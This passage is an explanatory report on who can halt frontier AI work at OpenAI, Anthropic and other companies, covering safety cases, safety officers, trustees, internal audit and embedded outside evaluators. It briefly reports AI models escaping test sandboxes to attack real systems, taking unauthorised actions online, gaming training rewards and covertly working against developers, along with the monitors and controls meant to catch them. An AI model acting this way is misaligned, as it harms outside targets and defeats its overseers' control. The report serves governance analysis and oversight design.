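OpenAI has not said how often anyone has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms matters because they create pressure to weaken an automatic stop. Uber delayed its car's braking because of them. A researcher who loses a week's work to a false alarm will want the monitor to be less sensitive, so someone else should decide whether to change it.

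### Safety cases before training

Control Room interrupts work that has already begun, but OpenAI has also proposed requiring researchers to justify the riskiest work in advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models.

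Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those already used in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models can behave unexpectedly.

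The main attraction of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the builder. Some of the people who had doubts about Starliner and Davis-Besse believed the burden fell on them. If a safety case is required, an incomplete argument is enough to stop the work. But the builder normally writes the argument, so the rule's value depends on the person who can reject that argument.

By November OpenAI had made part of this compulsory. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. If researchers start 500 such jobs a week and a careful review takes half a day, reviewing each job separately would occupy 50 people full time. One safety case will therefore probably have to cover many jobs, and somebody will have to notice when a job no longer fits its safety case.

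On 18 November OpenAI described how its safeguards work together. It requires safety reviews before employees or customers can use a model. During research, it keeps its most advanced models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of that isolation. It also monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. These measures should make emergencies rarer, so that less depends on someone stopping a model in time.

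OpenAI's account is vaguer about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording lets the company choose which decisions the advisory group sees. European device makers can similarly choose which processes to show their compliance officers. Under a stricter rule, the advisory group would receive every review of a model above a certain capability level, and OpenAI would need the committee's approval to restart training after a serious incident.

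### The lawsuit and the proposal for shared limits

In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. Bonta's office also negotiated the conditions of the restructuring, so it has been able to ask what the committee knew and when. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from within, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord.

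On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how capable their models may become, and raise those limits only as safety improves. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting by proving that it could monitor the model well enough. According to РБК-Україна, one aim is to avoid putting cautious companies at a commercial disadvantage.

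That aim is sensible, because much of the harm to a company from a long pause comes from rivals who keep going. If they had to stop at the same threshold, OpenAI would lose less by halting, and its leaders would have less reason to resist. OpenAI has already made a similar promise in its Charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards that promise, and asks the company to explain what it has done to prepare for keeping it.

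## Anthropic and other AI companies: safety officers, trustees and internal audit

In February 2026, nine months before OpenAI proposed shared limits, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its safety policy because it didn't want to commit to stopping while its competitors continued. Anthropic also distributes authority differently from OpenAI. One senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions to train and release models, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of its directors.

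### The officer and the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, makes its safety officer responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts, interpreting the policy and making sure there are enough resources to carry it out. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the safety officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the trustees receive the report afterwards.

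If both signatures are necessary, the officer can halt a release by refusing to sign. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. Unless the board has reserved those decisions, the chief executive could presumably replace the officer with someone more willing to sign.

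In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to intimidate than a junior safety engineer and understands the models, but also helps to build them and owns a lot of the company. Each co-founder holds more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a halt that lowered the share price by one dollar would cost Kaplan over $240 million on paper. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, but its policy sets no such condition for the officer.

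Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or not, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board on these reports every quarter. At least 200 employees also see the complete Risk Report, which makes it harder to approve a weak argument in private. However, the reporting procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a release is too dangerous can't use it if the policy allows the release.

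### Trustees who choose directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and the arrangement will continue after the sale. The Trust should have five independent trustees, and it plays no part in daily operations.

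The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release he wants, they would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with others who would overrule him. That might be fast enough to halt a training run lasting several months, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent already attacking another company.

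They have more direct powers over information. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave them the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and committed to briefing them regularly.

In one situation the trustees also have something close to a power to halt. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much the same risk, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees could refuse, but Risk Reports follow their own timetable and cover models that customers are already using, so a refusal might come months after the release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the approval rule applies only to Risk Reports. The board can also change the whole policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

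Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's safety policy gives this committee no role, whereas OpenAI's committee can delay a release. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on the nominations and corporate governance committee.

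Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. That needn't disqualify him, but trustees who have to approve or reject a Risk Report must understand the technical argument or have advisers who do.

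### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version dropped this promise, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

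The old promise always had exceptions. The original 2023 policy made one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level while it finished the required safeguards.

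Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that the old rule discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason to conclude that the model hadn't reached it.

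This second problem was probably real. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this threshold out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. An officer deciding such a close case knows that one answer will cost the company much more than the other. The rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

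Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky is right that the policy's text allowed revision, but Anthropic let people believe that the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund criticise the company for failing to correct that impression.

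They were also concerned that Anthropic had given up a useful signal. A pause by a leading developer would have attracted a lot of attention and might have led governments to act. A report that admits high risk while justifying a release is unlikely to have the same effect. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

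### When a rival's progress justifies going ahead

The change weakens the officer even though the job description still includes approving releases. Suppose Anthropic's experts put the chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the company considers 1 in 10,000 acceptable. Under a fixed limit, the officer refuses to approve the release and cites the limit.

Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, and nine tenths of the danger will exist whatever Anthropic does. The chief executive can argue that Anthropic's release is acceptable because it adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The rival's safety officer hears the same argument about Anthropic's model. Each argument is correct as long as the other company goes ahead, so both companies release their models, and the world faces at least the 1 in 1,000 risk that either officer would have refused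 under a fixed limit.

The decision also depends on a forecast of whether the rival will release its model. If the chance is only 50%, Anthropic's expected contribution is 5.5 in 10,000, more than five times the limit. The officer can order more tests of Claude but has much less evidence about a competitor's plans, and the chief executive may well know more about them.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has not yet matched its competitors' precautions and has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk. The promise doesn't apply when the evidence is unclear, so uncertainty favours going ahead, as it did at Davis-Besse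 when the NRC thought it needed proof of a leak.

Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its policy commits it to "strongly consider" doing so. An officer can still refuse to sign, but without a fixed limit the refusal rests on personal judgment, which a chief executive will find easier to dispute. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. This would add little burden and give the officer someone to appeal to before the release.

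### Anthropic's halts in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped or delayed some of its work several times that year. The training environments in the table are sets of tasks that a model learns from by earning rewards.

| When | What Anthropic halted | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | A training run for Claude Mythos Preview, which had learned to game its rewards | It discarded three days of training |
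| April | All changes to the training environments in regular use | About a month |
| From early April | Most new product features, while about 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | Until each team met set criteria, which most did by early summer |
| After the July incidents | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Both had resumed by 31 August |
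| After the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |

The last two halts followed a public embarrassment. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards for the tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compared Anthropic's response with the pauses at OpenAI.

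The halts in February and April are more encouraging because Anthropic made them before any such disclosure. During the April freeze, it flagged over a tenth of its training environments for faults and reinstated them only after fixing them. Its security team directed the company-wide work that began that month, and this work took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Few of the safety functions described so far could take staff away from the builder. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* noted that this happened around the time Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly over cybersecurity concerns.

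Anthropic has not published the cost of any of these halts. If the 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, their time cost about $19 million. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 at $16 billion, or $88 million a day, so the company could easily afford it. Anthropic may have lost considerably more from the features the engineers didn't build, and the product managers who had planned those features presumably missed targets as a result. The criteria for returning to normal work helped because a manager couldn't get engineers back early just by complaining.

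Halts harm customers more when they lose access to a model they already use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* described their frustration when Anthropic suspended its newest models in June, the same month it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Shareholders will soon bear some of the financial cost of halts too. Anthropic warns them in its filing that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but ABC News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the pressure for profits to test that commitment. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that it will slow down its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does too.

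The August pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, which included its largest planned training run. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable runs or releases until METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, finished reviewing the incidents. They also asked, for the second time, whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs.

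These questions matter because nobody had known there was anything to stop. Anthropic admitted in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its automatic monitors had also flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the faults stayed in training for longer. The company has since built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It is also tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

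### Twelve safety frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

The governance criteria covered decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent. That gap was wider than for any other part of the policies. Companies can cite cost to excuse this gap more easily than any other, but they have the least reason to call it difficult to close, since other industries have had boards and auditors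 for decades.

The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Companies also get credit for having a commitment, regardless of how good it is, which may help explain why Anthropic scored highly for an officer it could perhaps replace at will. The study came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

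METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the same companies and found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, eight for halting development, and only six for both. The table shows METR's findings on four of Anthropic's competitors alongside the decision-makers in their 2025 policies.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
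| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | A leadership team, after reviews by staff | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Unclear, though particular risks have designated owners | Yes | No |

Where a company's policy identifies a decision-maker, it is someone inside the company. Microsoft's arrangement looks the most independent of the builder, because the executives in charge of AI governance needn't be the ones who sell the product. However, those executives can delegate the decision. Meta makes a fairly firm promise to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk level if the company can't reduce the danger. xAI's policy describes procedures that the company "may utilize", so it would be hard to show that xAI had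 broken the policy.

### What an internal auditor could do

Internal auditors, the third line of defence, could check whether companies follow these rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chief audit executive who would report directly to the board and draw up an audit plan for its approval. Professional standards for internal auditors also expect the board to approve the audit budget and the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. These protections are stronger than those Anthropic's published policy gives its safety officer.

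The proposed audits could examine a company's models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities are reliable. They could examine the systems around the models, such as monitoring, access controls and incident response. Or they could examine how the company makes decisions, including who approved a release and whether anyone overrode an objection. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts and delays releases, and its findings go out of date quickly. Auditing decisions is cheaper and its findings stay current for longer, but a company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

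An audit of the surrounding systems might have helped Anthropic before July, because an auditor could have asked who was reading the network logs from outside tests. Auditors could also check the warnings that human reviewers have dismissed. If a tenth of the dismissals were mistakes, a random sample of 30 would include at least one mistake about 96 per cent of the time.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, while outsiders depend less on the company. Some secrets might be shown only to internal staff, or outsiders could examine them in a secure room. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers assess whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

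Yearly audits may be too slow, since leading companies release a major model about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. Three releases could go out between one audit and the next. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take more time from the safety staff, who have to answer the auditors' questions.

The auditors could not stop a release, however often they carried out audits. They could report that the officer never signed it, or that the chief executive had ignored a warning, and the board would then have to decide what to do. A board could instead rule in advance that the company may not release a model while a serious finding is unresolved. The auditors would then have the power to halt a release, and the builder would have a strong reason to dispute which findings are serious.

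## Outside evaluators: who pays them and whether they can stop anything

Unlike internal auditors, outside evaluators don't work for the company they examine. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that month.

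By the end of November, both companies had signed agreements with outside evaluators, on very different terms. Neither has announced giving any evaluator the power to halt anything. The evaluators can examine evidence, ask questions and, within limits, publish their findings, but the company decides how to respond.

### METR's six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks about the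 architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are better than seemed likely earlier that week, when Reuters reported that in negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published.

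Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic chooses the evaluators and assigns each one to a tier.

A METR report published on 5 November, from a separate project that began before the pledge, gives some idea of what publication can achieve. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He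 argued that the redacted details could help other developers speed up too. That is a good reason for some redactions, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies all of them.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on talking to staff |
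| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement quoted by ITPro. They also have four months, whereas the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents,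 whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they can speak to. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

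Employees therefore can't raise concerns quietly through Apollo. The restriction matters more because the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. All three have criticised the new terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them an employee's access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why, and said nobody had a good answer.

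Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) places great importance on a different right, the right to say publicly what Apollo couldn't examine. Apollo can publish something an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where the gaps were.

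Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The closest to such a check is a second, eight-week assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. For now, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises only a review of the tests themselves.

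### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it can't evaluate their models if they withdraw access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgment calls. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for deciding which redactions to contest.

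Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria say that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture may meet that test because it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers who run the joint group would still much prefer a favourable report.

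Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

### Turning the evaluator into a supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues, in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that evaluators need more than a desk and a right to publish. They propose putting a supervisor inside each leading AI company, with an employee's access and a short, published list of actions that the supervisor can stop:

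- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems

All participating companies would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop an action would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The company would also have to publish who can override a stop.

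The companies could adopt all of this without a new law by writing it into the contracts that already give evaluators access. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign isn't the only one to slow down.

The short list is the best part of the proposal because it lets a company see in advance what it is giving up and keeps the supervisor's job small enough for a few people. But the third item wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI asked permission to let those agents out of their sandbox, so a supervisor would have had nothing to refuse. The list would need a fourth item, such as restarting a test after agents have broken something, which OpenAI did before the attack.

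The time limits could also be too long. If the senior manager and the board each have two days to respond, a concern could take four days to reach the independent body, and the agents' attack lasted only a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. But the body they outline would have five to seven members, who would read companies' published answers about who holds control and would not inspect models. They compare its influence to that of a Swedish council of judges that can criticise a bill but can't block it. Such a body is poorly equipped to decide whether a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars should stay stopped for another week.

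Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The paper acknowledges that a company facing a very expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country, so it argues that lasting supervision will need a law. It also acknowledges that supervisors would still depend on the company for information, and that many would have worked for an AI company or would want to. The paper uses its fifty historical examples, from football referees to nuclear launch keys, to illustrate its principles, not as evidence that the measures would work for AI.

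### Credit Suisse had a supervisor with powers

The proposal's main model is bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that a bank can't stop paying its supervisor, that the supervisor's responses range from asking a question to issuing an order, and that everyone knows the strongest responses include freezing a product or withdrawing a licence. Amodei also used bank examiners as his model for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

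Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, is independent of the banks, which fund it through compulsory fees and levies, much as reactor owners pay the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports that it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, between 2018 and 2022. The reviews produced 382 points requiring action, 113 of which FINMA classed as high or critical risks. In March 2023, after customers had withdrawn enormous sums, the authorities arranged over a weekend for the rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse.

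Rosenbacke and colleagues say FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest. They cite no source for their account of the failure, but its outline is right. They conclude that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them, and therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act.

That would help, but it doesn't explain why FINMA held back. Closing a bank of that size could have started the panic that FINMA was trying to prevent, and the public would have borne much of the cost, so the bank's managers had little reason to expect FINMA to do it. FINMA had found the problems and could order the bank to fix them, but it had few ways to penalise delay. It couldn't take the milder step of fining the bank, and after the collapse it asked for that power, along with rules that would make individual senior managers responsible for particular decisions.

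This is an argument for giving supervisors of AI companies the power to order small stops. A supervisor whose only power was to shut down OpenAI would probably never use it. Delaying one training run for a week is much less drastic, so a supervisor could do it on modest evidence and reverse it if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

One collapse is also weak evidence of how well bank supervision works in general, because a bank that a supervisor quietly rescued from its own mistakes doesn't make the news. Supervision can begin without a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through the clearing house that settled payments between them, which could suspend or expel a member that failed. Expulsion harmed a bank because it needed the clearing house to do business, whereas an AI company today loses little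 by dismissing an evaluator. The paper suggests that investors, insurers and cloud providers could change that by insisting on supervision.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

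Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as medical device makers in Europe choose and pay their certifiers.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They picked 233 factories at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Because chance decided which factories were in which group, the two groups should have been similar at the start, so a later difference between them was probably due to the new system. It changed several things:

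- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also repeated measurements at factories that had stayed in it. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that random instrument error doesn't easily explain.

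Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory complying with the law. The new system cut this share by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely emissions vary among factories. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The improvement is modest, but valuable for a change in how auditors are hired and paid.

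The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements together. Auditors on fixed fees might still have invented readings if nobody had checked them, and the expectation of a check might have been enough to keep them honest even while the factory was paying. The trial supports using the measures together, and anyone who sets up a common fund for AI evaluators without the other measures shouldn't expect the same result.

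Some of the package would be hard to copy. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, which made random assignment easy, whereas so few organisations can do this work for AI that METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is also simple to repeat a measurement of dust in a cubic metre of air, but two good evaluators could examine the same AI model for a month and honestly disagree about whether it was dangerous.

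The auditors in Gujarat couldn't stop anything either, but their reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. The worst polluters had the most to fear from the regulator, and they cut their pollution the most. METR's reports go to the public and to the company it examined.

### Public money and assigned verifiers

In the United States, the closest thing to such a regulator for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) gives its budget as $15 million, enough for 30 testers if each costs $500,000 a year including equipment. Sexton, who works on AI policy at the think tank Third Way, wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year and require testing before release.

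Public funding makes evaluators financially independent of AI companies but exposes them to political pressure. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Embedded evaluators can't order an outside halt like this, and the people who did order it had not done the evaluations. Sexton worries that such decisions look political even when they aren't.

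One alternative is to license private verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. The companies would pay the verifiers, who Sexton fears could become rubber stamps. He also notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block it.

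*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a system closer to the one tested in Gujarat. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because there is no healthy market of verifiers yet. If one developed, each company would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its licence. Companies would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one company.

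A second verifier partly solves the problem of repeating a judgment. The two needn't agree, but if a chosen verifier always gave more favourable assessments than the assigned ones, the pattern would stand out after a few years. The power to halt would stay with senior federal officials. Their emergency orders would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

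Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to make sure that independent evaluators have funding and access. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, citing the FAA as an example. The company therefore accepts in principle that an outsider should be able to stop it, but it hasn't given that power to the outsiders it has already given access.

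### A levy in numbers

Suppose a common fund for AI evaluators needs $100 million a year, the amount Sexton wants for CAISI, and six hypothetical companies pay into it. Two have annual revenue of $70 billion each, one has $30 billion, and three have $10 billion each. A levy of 0.05 per cent on their combined revenue of $200 billion would raise the whole amount.

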